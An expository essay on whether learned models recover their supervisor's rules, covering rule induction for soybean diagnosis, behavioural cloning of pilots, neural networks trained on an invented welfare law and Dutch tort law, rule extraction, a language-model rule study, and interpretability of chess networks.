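That is good evidence that people can make decisions without being able to state adequate rules for them, but weaker evidence that AQ11 found the rules the specialists used. The two sets of rules had different purposes. An expert who describes a disease mentions its typical symptoms, including those that other diseases share. AQ11 needs only enough conditions to exclude the other diseases in its examples, so it can drop a typical symptom and keep an incidental one that separates the cases.

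The comparison also covers only one crop and one expert, and it is hard to repeat exactly. *Soybean Disease Diagnosis* (1992), a note on the data, discusses differences between the 1980 paper and the files researchers later shared.

In *Capturing expertise by rule induction*, Bloomfield asks whether an induced rule states the expert's own rule of thumb or merely accounts for the expert's competence. A common safeguard was to show the rule to the expert and keep it only if it seemed plausible. Bloomfield doubts that this proves much, because a rule can seem reasonable to experts who don't use it, and experts may say what they think the programmer wants to hear. The soybean result gives another reason for doubt. If the pathologist's own rules did so badly, the pathologist's approval of someone else's rules can't show that they describe how pathologists diagnose.

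### Cloned pilots

Pilots make many decisions too quickly to put into words. Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992), in *Learning to Fly*, recorded what people did in a flight simulator and trained a program to reproduce it, a method known as behavioural cloning. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes the experiment in detail. Three people each flew the same route 30 times. They took off, climbed to 2,000 feet, levelled out, turned right, turned back, lined up with the runway, descended and landed. The simulator logged the state of the aircraft whenever the pilot moved a control, which gave about 90,000 events.

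A program called C4.5 turned the logs into decision trees. It finds the test, such as whether the airspeed is above zero, that best separates the pilot's different actions. It splits the events by the result and repeats this within each group, then prunes branches that rest on too little evidence. The team built a separate tree for each of four controls in each of seven stages, so each pilot's clone consisted of 28 trees. They pruned each tree further until it could no longer fly the plane, and kept the smallest version that still could.

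The clones could fly the whole route, including the landing, and they flew very smoothly because pruning had removed many of the pilots' inconsistent movements. But the rules did not include the pilots' goals. One clone's take-off rule was to pull the stick back until the nose reached an angle of 4 on the simulator's scale. Because the controls respond with a delay, the nose usually rose to about 11, which was close to what the pilot achieved but appeared nowhere in the rule.

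The left turn is similar. A pilot has to bank the aircraft and pull its nose up at the same time. In the clone, separate, unconnected trees control the bank and the nose. The first tree tilts the wings, and the second responds to the tilt by pulling back the stick. The trees are coordinated only through their effects on the aircraft, and neither represents a turn.

The logs also did not record what the pilots were responding to. The team paired each action with the aircraft's state a moment earlier to allow for reaction time, but they could not know the actual stimulus, and pilots often act on what they expect to happen next. Each pilot also flew differently. For example, a pilot can hold a steady altitude by adjusting the throttle or by repeatedly correcting the angle of the nose. The team therefore never mixed data from different pilots, because the combined examples would have shown different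 actions in similar situations.

Bain and Sammut report that a clone can fail entirely in a situation outside the range of its training data. It has learned which action went with which state, but it has no representation of a goal from which it could work out a new action. The team had even written by hand the code that determined when one stage ended and the next began.

A highly practised pilot can be a worse source of training data, because rarely drifting off course leaves few examples in the log of getting back on course. Like the robot that pushed switches, the clone then has not learned how to recover from its own small errors. A less steady pilot's log contains more mistakes but also more recoveries. Bain and Sammut note that training with noise makes a clone somewhat more robust, much as varied starting heights helped the robot. Pruning may reduce this robustness, because some of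 the untidy actions it removes are corrections after a lapse of attention.

Researchers disagreed somewhat about what the clones represented. Michie and Camacho (1994), in *Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data*, describe them as symbolic representations of behaviour below the level of conscious thought. Bratko (1997) sets a more demanding aim, to understand what the operator is doing and why, in terms of goals, plans and causal relations. The take-off rule fits Michie and Camacho's description, but it doesn't meet Bratko's aim because it doesn't include the operator's goal.

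Later systems supplied the goals in different ways. *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly* describes a program by Isaac and Sammut that learned the goal settings separately from the skill of achieving them. The paper reports that the program could then reuse what it had learned on a route with new manoeuvres. This is better evidence that the program had captured something about the pilot's aims than another successful flight along the old route would be.

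Bain and Sammut also describe CHURPS, a system that started from an expert's estimates of how strongly each control affects each goal. A planning program used these estimates to choose controls for every combination of small and large deviations, including cases where some controls had failed. C4.5 then compressed the plans into decision trees. The supervisor here was the planning program, whose steps are known. It kept a list of goals, chose a control for each and checked for side effects. The trees reproduce its choices without keeping a list of goals. They can cope with broken controls because the planner had already covered those cases.

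### One function in two logical forms

A simple rule can become hard to recognize when a learner's language cannot express it directly. Bloomfield gave ten points on a plane to Expert-Ease, a commercial program based on C4.5's predecessor. The correct answer was "yes" if X = Y and "no" otherwise. Expert-Ease could compare a coordinate only with a fixed number, not with the other coordinate, so its tree cut the plane into rectangles. A "yes" rectangle that contains both (3, 3) and (6, 6) also contains (3, 6), where the answer is "no". A perfect tree would therefore need a separate rectangle for every point on the line, and a reader would not find "X = Y" in the list of rectangles.

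The same thing can happen when the language is able to express the supervisor's function exactly. Suppose a doctor orders a scan for any of three reasons, each a pair of findings:

(a and b) or (c and d) or (e and f)

The following rule orders a scan for exactly the same patients:

(a or c or e) and (a or c or f) and (a or d or e) and (a or d or f) and (b or c or e) and (b or c or f) and (b or d or e) and (b or d or f)

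Each of the eight clauses takes one finding from each pair. If a patient has both a and b, every clause holds, because every clause contains one or the other. If no pair is complete, each pair has a missing finding, and a clause made up of three missing findings fails. The two rules therefore agree on all 64 combinations of findings, 37 of which lead to a scan.

The doctor's reasons are visible in the first form but not in the second. A reader of the second form sees eight requirements, each of which a patient can meet in three ways, and would have trouble guessing that the doctor had three reasons. The pairs can still be recovered, because the two findings in each pair, such as a and b, are exactly the ones that never share a clause. But a reader has to suspect that there are pairs before looking for them.

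The choice of form also affects how hard the rule is to learn. Pitt and Valiant proved this in *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* (1988). A rule in the second form can be learned by elimination:

1. List every clause that joins up to three findings, or their negations, with "or". Six findings give 232 clauses.
2. For each patient whom the doctor sends for a scan, delete the clauses that the patient fails.
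3. Order a scan for a new patient who meets all the remaining clauses.

The eight correct clauses always survive, because every patient whom the doctor scans meets them. The program can therefore err only by refusing a scan that the doctor would order, and correcting each such mistake deletes at least one wrong clause. Once the program has processed all 37 kinds of patient who get a scan, only the eight correct clauses remain. The method stays practical as the number of findings grows. For 100 findings, there are about 1.3 million clauses to check.

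If the program has to write its rule in the first form, with at most three reasons, the task becomes much harder. Pitt and Valiant showed that it is as hard as the well-known problem of deciding whether the points in a network can be coloured with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Nobody knows a fast method that works for every large network, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

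The puzzle can be turned into a learning problem in which each point stands for one finding. For each point, there is a patient who lacks only that finding, and the doctor orders a scan. For each line, there is a patient who lacks only the two findings at its ends, and the doctor doesn't order a scan. If a colouring exists, three reasons fit all these patients. The "red" reason requires every finding whose point isn't red, and the other two follow the same pattern. A patient whose only missing finding is red satisfies the red reason. A patient who lacks two findings joined by a line satisfies none of the reasons, because the two findings have different colours and so every reason requires at least one of them.

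Conversely, any three reasons that fit the patients can be turned into a colouring by giving each point the colour of a reason that its patient satisfies. Two joined points can't share a reason, because that reason would require neither finding and so would also apply to the patient who lacks both. A program that could always find three such reasons quickly could therefore solve the colouring puzzle quickly.

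This result is about the worst case. With six findings there are only about 64 million possible sets of three reasons, so a computer could try them all. The result also depends on the limit of three reasons. AQ11 avoids the difficulty by adding alternatives until it has covered every case, but it may use more than the supervisor did. Still, the result shows that the supervisor's answers can be enough for a program to learn the function efficiently, even when it can't feasibly state the function in terms of the supervisor's reasons.

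### Correcting rules one at a time

Rules can be useful even if they aren't the ones the supervisor follows. In Davis's example, one new rule removed one wrong bacterium and restored two missing ones, because it let other rules use the organism's family. The expert could see which rule had failed, dispute its conclusion and change that rule without touching the rest of the program. By contrast, the earlier nearest-neighbour classifier needed 256 new labels when one feature in the supervisor's rule changed. Despite his criticism, Clancey defended MYCIN's rules on similar grounds. They were easy to write and test, and writing medical knowledge down let people examine and improve it.

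This defence is strongest when each rule serves one clear purpose. If the doctor decides that "e and f" is no longer a reason for a scan, a programmer can delete that part of the first form and leave the rest alone. In the second form, the same decision removes the third finding from all eight clauses and reduces them to four. MYCIN's rules had some of the same trouble. Moving a condition could change the order of the questions, and Clancey thought that a physician new to the system would struggle to revise its table of protein levels without an explanation of why the numbers were correct.

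Induced rules are even less stable. Bloomfield warns that one more training example can make Expert-Ease produce a substantially different tree, with tests on features that the old one never used. An expert who had checked the old tree or corrected it by hand would have to start again. Researchers can inspect a rule to see what it does, regardless of whether an expert wrote it, a program induced it or someone extracted it from a neural network. But to find out whether the supervisor follows the same rule, they also need evidence about the supervisor.

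## Neural networks trained on cases decided by a known law

Nobody could compare the soybean rules with the ones the specialists really used, because the specialists could not state them. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing a law first and generating the decided cases from it. Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, did this with an invented welfare benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. An applicant must meet six conditions:

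1. The applicant has reached pension age (60 for a woman, 65 for a man).
2. The applicant paid contributions in at least four of the last five years.
3. The applicant is the patient's spouse.
4. The applicant is not absent from the UK.
5. The applicant has no more than £3,000 in capital.
6. The hospital is within a certain distance if the patient is an in-patient, and beyond it if the patient is an out-patient.

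The third and fourth conditions each depend on a single yes-or-no fact. The first and last are more complicated. In the first, sex matters only between the ages of 60 and 65, and in the last, a long journey qualifies some applicants but disqualifies others.

A program generated 2,400 training cases. Half of the applicants met every condition. The other 1,200 were divided into six equal groups, each made to fail one particular condition. The program filled in their remaining facts at random. Bench-Capon added 52 meaningless inputs to the 12 relevant ones to see whether these would interfere. He trained three networks, with one, two and three hidden layers (the layers between input and output). They scored 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75%, respectively, on 2,000 new cases from the same program.

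He then tested the age condition separately, using male and female applicants aged 0 to 100, in steps of five, who met all the other conditions. The networks with one and two hidden layers approved almost everyone, including small children. The three-layer network's decisions depended somewhat on age and sex, but its age threshold was much too low and differed by 15 years between men and women instead of 5. It was also the least accurate of the three on ordinary cases. In a similar test of the distance condition, all three networks approved everyone.

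### Why four conditions were enough

The networks could score so well because most refused applicants failed several conditions at once. Suppose a network tests only conditions 2 to 5 and ignores the other two. It correctly refuses the 800 applicants whom the program made fail one of those four. The program made the other 400 fail on age or distance, but their other facts are random. Bench-Capon assumed, as an approximation, that a random applicant fails any given condition half the time. Each of the four tested conditions therefore rules out half of the remaining applicants, leaving 200, 100, 50 and finally 25, whom the network wrongly accepts. With 25 mistakes in 2,400 cases, the network is right about 99% of the time.

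The three networks scored only 72% to 77% on applicants who failed exactly one condition or none, so they had not fully learned even four of the six conditions. A network that applied four conditions perfectly and ignored the other two would score 83%, because it would approve the qualified half and refuse four sixths of the rest.

Bench-Capon then retrained the networks on 1,200 qualified applicants and 1,200 who each failed a single condition. The three-layer network never got much above 80%. The one-layer network's score on single-failure cases rose from 72.25% to 97.91%. Retraining also produced a clear age threshold, at 45 for women and 50 for men. Both were 15 years too low, but the 5-year gap was correct. The answer now changed with distance too, at about 40 miles instead of the correct 50. The one-layer network scored 99.25% on the original test both before and after retraining, so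 that test did not detect any of these changes.

It is hard to say which training set is more like real life. Bench-Capon thought that real claims might resemble the second set, since people seldom apply for a benefit they have no chance of getting. Refused applicants would then tend to fail one or two conditions, and only narrowly. But this assumes that applicants have some understanding of the rules.

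### The replication

Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the experiment with modern software, 50 times for each combination of network and training set. They fixed the distance limit at 50 miles and added a training set of 50,000 cases, in case the original networks had simply seen too little data. These are the average scores for one hidden layer:

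| Training cases | Ordinary test | Single-failure test | Age condition | Distance condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400, random other failures | 99.0% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 2,400, single failures | 96.1% | 90.5% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000, random other failures | 99.8% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 50,000, single failures | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% |
| *Approving everyone* | 50% | 50% | 42.5% | 50% |

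More data of the original kind helped only a little with the two missing conditions. The score of 99.8% is also about what a network could have achieved while ignoring age and distance completely. In this version of the data, a random applicant had a 19% chance of meeting the contributions condition, a 30% chance of having little enough capital, and a 50% chance of meeting each of conditions 3 and 4. So only about 1.4% of the applicants made to fail on age or distance met all four other conditions, and these are the only applicants such a network would have had to get wrong.

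The team also tried a simplified benefit with only the age and distance conditions and no meaningless inputs. The networks learned both conditions almost perfectly from either kind of training data, so networks of this type can represent them. In the full problem, the other four conditions already accounted for nearly all the refusals, which left few errors for training to correct.

Other learning programs trained on cases about the same benefit had trouble with different conditions. *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law*, by Steging, Renooij and colleagues, reviews several of them. One, called HeRo, produced an accurate set of rules that left out contributions. Another also had trouble with contributions until an expert explained six of its mistakes. Its rules were then very accurate, though the distance threshold was slightly wrong. There was more than one way to decide the cases accurately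 without learning every condition, and which one a program found depended partly on how it learned.

### Dutch tort law

A shorter paper by Steging and colleagues, with the same main title, applies the method to a real law. Two articles of the Dutch civil code determine when someone who causes damage must repair it. With ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the rule is:

duty to repair = damage ∧ cause ∧ imputable ∧ unlawful ∧ ¬(statute ∧ ¬purpose)

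imputable = fault ∨ law ∨ opinion

unlawful = unwritten ∨ (statute ∧ ¬justified) ∨ (right ∧ ¬justified)

An act is imputable to someone if it was their fault, or if law or common opinion makes them answerable for its cause. An act is unlawful if it breaks an unwritten rule of proper conduct, or if, without justification, it breaks a statutory duty or violates a right. The last part of the first line removes the duty to repair if the act broke a statute that was not meant to prevent this kind of damage.

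The paper's text uses the names "imputable" and "unlawful" the other way round, but the wording of the civil code and the sizes of the team's test sets both support the version above.

The rule uses ten yes-or-no facts, so there are 1,024 possible cases, 112 of them with a duty to repair. The team trained networks on either 5,000 examples, which the paper describes as covering all the cases, or 500 examples, which contained 35.35% of them. In both sets, half the examples had a duty to repair. The network with three hidden layers had these average scores:

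| Test | Always answering "yes" | Trained on 500 examples | Trained on all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| General (half with a duty) | 50% | 98.23% | 99.86% |
| All 1,024 cases | 10.94% | 96.83% | 99.76% |
| Unlawfulness | 66.67% | 92.96% | 99.67% |
| Imputability | 87.5% | 91.45% | 99.50% |

The networks with one and two hidden layers scored 100% on every test after training on all cases. They computed the same function as the law, but according to the paper, a lookup table would have done just as well.

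The smaller training set is more interesting because the network had to generalise. In the imputability test, every other condition holds, so only imputability decides the answer. The test has 128 cases, from 16 ways to meet the other conditions and 8 combinations of fault, law and opinion. The act is imputable unless all three grounds are absent, so "no duty" is correct in 16 cases. The network scored 91.45%, only about four points more than the 87.5% it would get by always answering "duty".

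The cause is probably much the same as in the welfare experiment. Of the 912 cases without a duty, only 16 fail on imputability alone. The 35.35% figure is what one would expect if the smaller training set contained all 112 cases with a duty and 250 of the 912 without one. If so, that set typically included four or five cases in which imputability decided the outcome. Ignoring the condition entirely would have lowered the network's score on the general test by less than one percentage point.

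### Two tables that disagree

Steging and colleagues write that the network trained on the smaller set wrongly imputed the act in 87.5% of the non-imputable cases, and conclude that the networks largely ignored imputability. The figure would mean 14 mistakes in 16 cases. It comes from a table of the network's average outputs, which gives 0.875 for cases where the answer should be 0.

The accuracy table implies fewer misjudged cases. A score of 91.45% on 128 cases means an average of about 11 mistakes. Even if all of them were on non-imputable cases, the network would have misjudged only about 11 of the 16, or 68%. Graded outputs, such as 0.7 for an uncertain "yes", would not explain the difference, because an average of 0.875 would still require at least 12 of the 16 outputs to be above one half.

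The tables are also inconsistent for unlawfulness, but in the opposite direction. The average output for lawful acts was 0.018, or about one mistake in 56 cases, and the table shows no mistakes on unlawful acts. But an accuracy of 92.96% on 168 cases means about 12 mistakes.

The longer paper by Steging and colleagues prints the same two tables and doesn't explain the difference. The output table may show a single run, although its caption describes the figures as means. Both unexpected figures correspond to whole numbers of cases (14/16 and 1/56), and both would be within the normal variation between runs. This is a guess from the numbers, and checking it would require the original results.

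The accuracy table still supports the weaker conclusion that the networks learned the condition badly, though "largely ignored" is too strong. On average, the three-layer network recognised at least 5 of the 16 non-imputable acts, and the two-layer network, which scored 94.38%, recognised at least 8.

### A test for people who know the rule

From these experiments, Steging and colleagues derive a general test in three steps:

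1. Measure the system's ordinary accuracy, and continue only if it is high enough.
2. Use expert knowledge to design dedicated test sets, each aimed at one part of the rule.
3. Compare the system's answers on those sets with the correct ones.

They compare this to unit testing, in which programmers check each part of a program separately. The method works for any kind of classifier because it uses only the classifier's answers. If it shows that a network ignores a condition, the designer can repair the training data by adding cases that depend on that condition.

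The second step limits where the test can be used. Bench-Capon could see that two conditions were missing only because he had written them himself. Sex, for example, did not appear more important in the network's weights than some of the meaningless inputs. The test is useful to a government office that wants to automate its own regulations, but less so to a researcher who wants to discover how experienced judges decide, because a judge may rely on a condition that nobody has thought to test.

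Bench-Capon accepted that a researcher with hypotheses could use a network to check and refine them. But he noted that this takes away much of the appeal of neural networks, which were supposed to spare people the work of analysing the law.

### Reading rules out of a network

Rule extraction is a way to try to turn a network's weights into readable rules. If it worked in general, it could reveal a condition that nobody suspected. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) describes a method for networks that a program has built from an expert's rough rules. Each unit starts out representing a term in the rules, with large weights on the terms it depends on. Training on examples then adjusts the weights.

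*Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, an earlier paper by Towell and Shavlik, illustrates extraction with a unit called Z. Z has seven inputs, each on or off, and becomes active if their weighted total exceeds 10.9. Inputs A, C and F have weights near 6, and the other four have weights near 1.

1. The method groups similar weights and replaces them with their averages, 6.1 and 1.1.
2. It removes any group that can't affect the result. One large input and all four small ones add up to 10.5, which is too little, while two large inputs add up to 12.2, which is enough without help. The small inputs therefore never matter.
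3. It keeps the weights fixed and retrains the thresholds, because the first two steps may have changed when units become active.
4. It writes the result as a rule: if 2 of {A, C, F} are on, then Z.

This form suits some legal conditions well. For example, "at least four of the last five years" is a single rule in this form, but it would take five rules if each had to list four particular years.

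Towell and Shavlik tested the method on two problems of recognising meaningful sites in DNA. Before training, the rough rules classified 50% of the examples correctly on one problem and 61% on the other. After training, the extracted rules were at least as accurate on new examples as the networks they came from. For one problem, about ten rules replaced a network of 3,000 links.

The accuracy of the extracted rules is how often they agree with the supervisor, and their fidelity is how often they agree with the network. In some of Towell and Shavlik's tests, the rules were more accurate than the network, so they must have disagreed with it on some cases. Extraction probably removed details that fitted only the training examples, which made the rules better at classifying DNA but less faithful to the network. Towell and Shavlik also warn that the small weights the method discards can add up,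 and that unless the rules copy a unit exactly, there is no limit on the kinds of differences this can cause.

High fidelity on ordinary cases doesn't show that the rules describe what the network does either. Bench-Capon's one-layer network gave the same answer as the six-condition law on 99.25% of ordinary cases, even though it ignored two of the six conditions. If someone had presented that law as a rule extracted from the network, its fidelity would have been 99.25%. The dedicated test sets would have exposed the mistake, so testing fidelity requires the same unusual cases as testing accuracy. High fidelity does show that people can use the rules to predict the network's answers on similar cases.

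If the rules matched the network's output on every possible input, that would show only that the two compute the same function. Towell and Shavlik's method offers some further evidence about the network's procedure, because each rule describes a particular unit, and a researcher could check the rule by intervening on that unit. But the labels in the rules are correct only if the units keep their original meanings during training, which Towell and Shavlik found they usually did. The method doesn't work on networks that start with random weights, because their units have no original meanings.

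Rules that accurately describe a network can still mislead someone about the supervisor. The DNA network came to ignore many of the biologists' original rules, and another learning program dropped the same ones. Towell and Shavlik treat this agreement as evidence about the biology. In the welfare experiment, though, networks dropped two correct conditions because these were hardly needed to classify the examples. So the dropped DNA rules may be wrong, or they may be correct but unnecessary for telling these examples apart.

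Newer tools often list the most influential inputs without stating a rule. In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij applied one of these tools, SHAP, to the welfare networks. SHAP uses a method from game theory to divide the credit for an output among the inputs. For the network trained on 2,400 cases with random other failures, sex and patient type were missing from the 20 most influential inputs, which correctly suggested a problem. For the network trained on 50,000 such cases, SHAP rated both patient type and distance as highly influential, but the network scored only 64.4% on the distance condition. The network used the relevant inputs incorrectly, which a list of influential inputs can't show.

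### Language models and the purpose of a rule

Researchers can't simply repeat the welfare experiment on a large language model, because it learns from a vast collection of text rather than from cases generated from one law. They can still construct cases in which two possible grounds for a decision would lead to different decisions. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026) does this with a rule's wording and its purpose. In one story, a restaurant bans dogs to stop noisy pets from disturbing customers. A well-behaved service dog violates only the rule's wording, while a squawking parrot violates only its purpose.

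The models' training data might have included earlier published stories of this kind, so the team wrote new ones after that data ended. In the first of five experiments, 115 people and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, judged whether someone had broken the rule. The rule's wording and purpose both affected all four models' judgments in both the old and new stories. Wording had slightly less effect on people's judgments in the new stories, which the team had not expected, and the same was true for every model. Later experiments brought the total to 13 models, and the effects of wording and purpose persisted when the team changed the instructions or the rating scale.

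Nunes and colleagues conclude that the models have a general ability to apply rules. The results are good evidence that the models weren't just repeating memorised answers to particular stories. They are weaker evidence that the models weren't relying on similarity, because the new stories closely match the old ones. For example, a guide dog becomes a service dog, and a monkey becomes a parrot. A system that compared stories by meaning could reuse many of the old answers, much as a nearest-neighbour classifier does.

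The supervisor is also less well defined than in the legal experiments. The team compared the models with a group of people whose procedure is unknown, so there was no correct function to check the models against. And each story states the purpose of its rule, so the experiment does not test whether a model could supply a missing purpose, as a physician can for the rule against giving tetracycline to young children.

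## Chess networks trained on the results of a search

A chess engine is a better-defined supervisor than a group of people, because its procedure is a program that anyone can read. The engine tries out its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own next moves and so on, then estimates how good the resulting positions are and works backwards from those estimates. Suppose White has two moves. After the first, Black can choose between a reply that leaves White with a 90% chance of winning and one that leaves 20%. After the second, the replies leave 60% or 55%. Black will choose the reply that is worse for White, so the first move is worth 20% and the second 55%, and the engine plays the second. If the engine examines the second move first, it can skip any remaining replies to the other move once it finds the 20% reply, because that move is then worth at most 20%.

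A network trained on the engine's results receives positions and the values or moves the search returned, but not the lines the search examined. If it learns to give similar answers, it may judge positions without looking ahead, or it may carry out something like a search internally.

### Copying Stockfish without a search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took 10 million games from the chess site Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a leading engine, rate every legal move in every position. Stockfish took 50 milliseconds per move, or about 1.5 seconds for a typical position with 30 legal moves. A single copy of the program would have needed about 24 years to produce all 15.3 billion ratings.

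Stockfish measures an advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The team converted this into a chance of winning:

win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

An advantage of one pawn gives about 59%, and three pawns about 75%. The team then divided the range from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins, which turned predicting a value into a classification task. Their largest network has 270 million adjustable numbers. It receives a position and one legal move, and gives a probability to each bin. To choose a move, a program runs the network once for every legal move, without generating the opponent's replies, and plays the move with the highest expected value.

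The network is a strong player, with a rating of 2299 against other programs on Lichess, but the version of Stockfish that supplied its labels reached 2713. Under the standard Elo formula, a 414-point gap means the stronger player is expected to score about 92%, counting a draw as half a win. On 10,000 chess puzzles, the network found the complete solution 95.4% of the time and Stockfish 99.8%, which means the network failed on about 460 puzzles and Stockfish on about 20.

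Against human players, the network's rating was 2895, which is grandmaster level on Lichess. This rating isn't on the same scale as Stockfish's 2713. Most people on Lichess rarely play against programs, so the same rating may reflect a different playing strength in each group. People also tend to resign when they are clearly losing, whereas programs play on and give the network more chances to make a mistake.

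The network can't have solved the puzzles by recalling stored positions, because only 1.33% of the starting positions were in its training data. For ordinary test positions the share was 14.7%, and most of the overlap came from opening moves. The network could still have compared the puzzles with similar positions it had seen. But looking alike is a poor guide in chess, because moving one piece by one square can turn the best move into a blunder, much as changing one feature reversed the answer under the odd-number rule. If the network does compare positions, it must have learned which differences matter.

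Ruoss and colleagues conclude that a network can learn an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based algorithm. The network's scores are good evidence that it approximates the function the search computes, but they provide little evidence about the steps it uses. One of the team's smaller experiments, which varied the number of layers while keeping the number of adjustable values fixed, is slightly more informative. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with two layers, 79.5% with eight and 81.3% with sixteen. More layers allow more consecutive steps, which a search would need, but so would many other computations. Accuracy also didn't rise steadily, since four layers did worse than two and thirty-two did no better than eight.

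### Information missing from the inputs and labels

Some of the network's failures come from information missing from its input. A chess game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but the input describes only the current position, not the earlier moves. The network therefore can't detect when an otherwise winning move would end the game in a draw. The team added a check that sets a move's value to 50% if it would make a position occur for the third time, but the network still can't plan ahead to avoid being forced into such a draw.

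Another problem arises when the network is winning easily. If Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of a score in centipawns. The team converted all such reports to 100%, so the labels did not distinguish a mate in three from a mate in five. In one game, a smaller version of the network passed over a mate in three and started on a mate in five. Because the network keeps no record of its plan, it might keep switching to a different mate until it makes a mistake or the game is drawn.

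To remedy this, the team consulted Stockfish again. If the network's five best moves all had a value above 99% and Stockfish also valued them all above 99%, the program played whichever of the five Stockfish rated highest. So the network had a little help from its supervisor during games, but only in positions it was already winning.

A chess master who analysed some of the games also found occasional tactical mistakes. Neither the missing history nor the merged labels would explain these. An engine that searches can usually catch them by trying the opponent's reply.

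### Legal moves and good moves

The rules of chess and the search for a good move are separate parts of the supervisor, and a network could learn one without the other. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested this with positions excluded from their network's training data. They started with the same collection of positions and removed every position that can arise only after a pawn has been promoted, such as one with three white queens. They then trained a network of the same size on the remaining positions, with Stockfish's best move as the only label. They did not give the network the rules or prevent it from choosing illegal moves.

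| Test positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | Among Stockfish's top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 56.3% | 79.5% |
| More pieces of one kind than at the start | 97.2% | 30.5% | 39.5% |
| Starting positions with shuffled back rows | 96.5% | 22.7% | 52.2% |
| Two kings, 2–4 rooks and 3–15 knights | 90.2% | 2.0% | 3.7% |

The network mostly followed the rules even on boards with many knights, where its choices almost never matched Stockfish's. On a set of puzzles of the excluded kind, its only illegal moves involved pinned pieces, which may not move if that would expose the king. It made this mistake in 4 of the 342 puzzles with a pinned piece, so it had learned even this less obvious rule fairly well.

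The columns on Stockfish's choices are harder to compare, because a starting position has many good moves and an endgame may have only one. Full games give a clearer measure. Mészáros and colleagues entered the network in a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It finished between levels 2 and 3 in standard chess, but between levels 0 and 1 in Chess960, a variant with shuffled back rows. Stockfish can search from a shuffled position just as it does from the usual one, whereas the network seems to have relied partly on patterns specific to standard games. On Lichess, the network's ratings in the two variants were almost equal. The team suggests this is because the network's opponents there, many of them human, also rely on familiar patterns and openings.

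The network did worst in Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king and Black wins by capturing all the pawns. Standard Stockfish can't play Horde either, because as Black it would try to checkmate a king that doesn't exist, so the team had to use a different engine as the opponent. Since Stockfish has no Horde moves to copy, the result is evidence about the network's flexibility but not about how well it copied Stockfish.

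### A search guided by an earlier network

The evidence about internal steps comes from Leela Chess Zero, an engine that combines a neural network with a tree search. Given a position, the network's policy output assigns each legal move a probability, and its value output estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The search uses both. It repeatedly follows a path from the current position to a new one, has the network evaluate the new position, and passes the value back along the path. At each step it follows the move with the highest score:

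score = Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Q is the average value the search has found so far in positions that follow the move, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. P is the probability the network gives the move, N is the number of times the search has visited the move, and c controls how much the search explores.

Suppose the search has made 100 visits from a position, with c = 2. A quiet move has a probability of 0.6 and 79 visits, a sacrifice has a probability of 0.05 and 4 visits, and both have an average value of 0.1. The quiet move scores 0.1 + 12/80 = 0.25 and the sacrifice scores 0.1 + 1/5 = 0.3, so the search visits the sacrifice next. If it then finds a forced win after the sacrifice, the sacrifice's Q rises and the search visits it more and more often.

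The policy output is trained to match the share of search visits that each move receives. The supervisor is a search guided by an earlier Leela network, and the new network has to produce in a single pass what the search found by running a similar network many times. In positions where the search confirmed the earlier network's first choice, the new network could match the target by copying that network. Positions where the obvious move is wrong are more informative about whether the new network has learned anything like the search.

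### Signs of look-ahead

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela's policy output without the surrounding search. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solves and a weaker one doesn't. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The knight sacrifice makes little sense without the rook move, which is the third move because the team counts each player's turn as one.

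Leela's network has 15 layers and keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each of the 64 squares. In every layer, 24 components called attention heads pass information between squares. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, which determine how much information each square receives from every other. This structure let the team look for information about the third move at the square where the piece would land.

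The researchers first altered each puzzle slightly, for instance by moving or removing a piece. They chose changes that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but barely affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle, replacing the numbers for one square in one layer with those from the altered version. If the correct move became less likely, the original numbers must have carried information that Leela needed.

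In layer 10, doing this to the third move's landing square reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the first move's landing square and the altered square, the most influential of the remaining 61 squares had an average effect of 0.55. The network's choice of the current move therefore depended partly on information linked to a future move.

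A second intervention located part of the path that information takes from the third move's landing square to the first's. In an attention head labelled L12H12, one weight controls this flow. Setting that weight to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, a larger effect than setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together. The team also found heads whose weights follow the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. Blocking information from leaving the third move's landing square through the heads for the relevant piece reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

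Finally, they trained a probe to find the third move's landing square from the network's internal numbers, given the first move's landing square. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. The interventions are stronger evidence, but the probe makes it less likely that the landing square was important for some unrelated reason.

Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that were hard to solve without looking ahead, so their results don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary games. They also followed only the best line in each puzzle, so they did not test whether the network compares several lines, as a search does.

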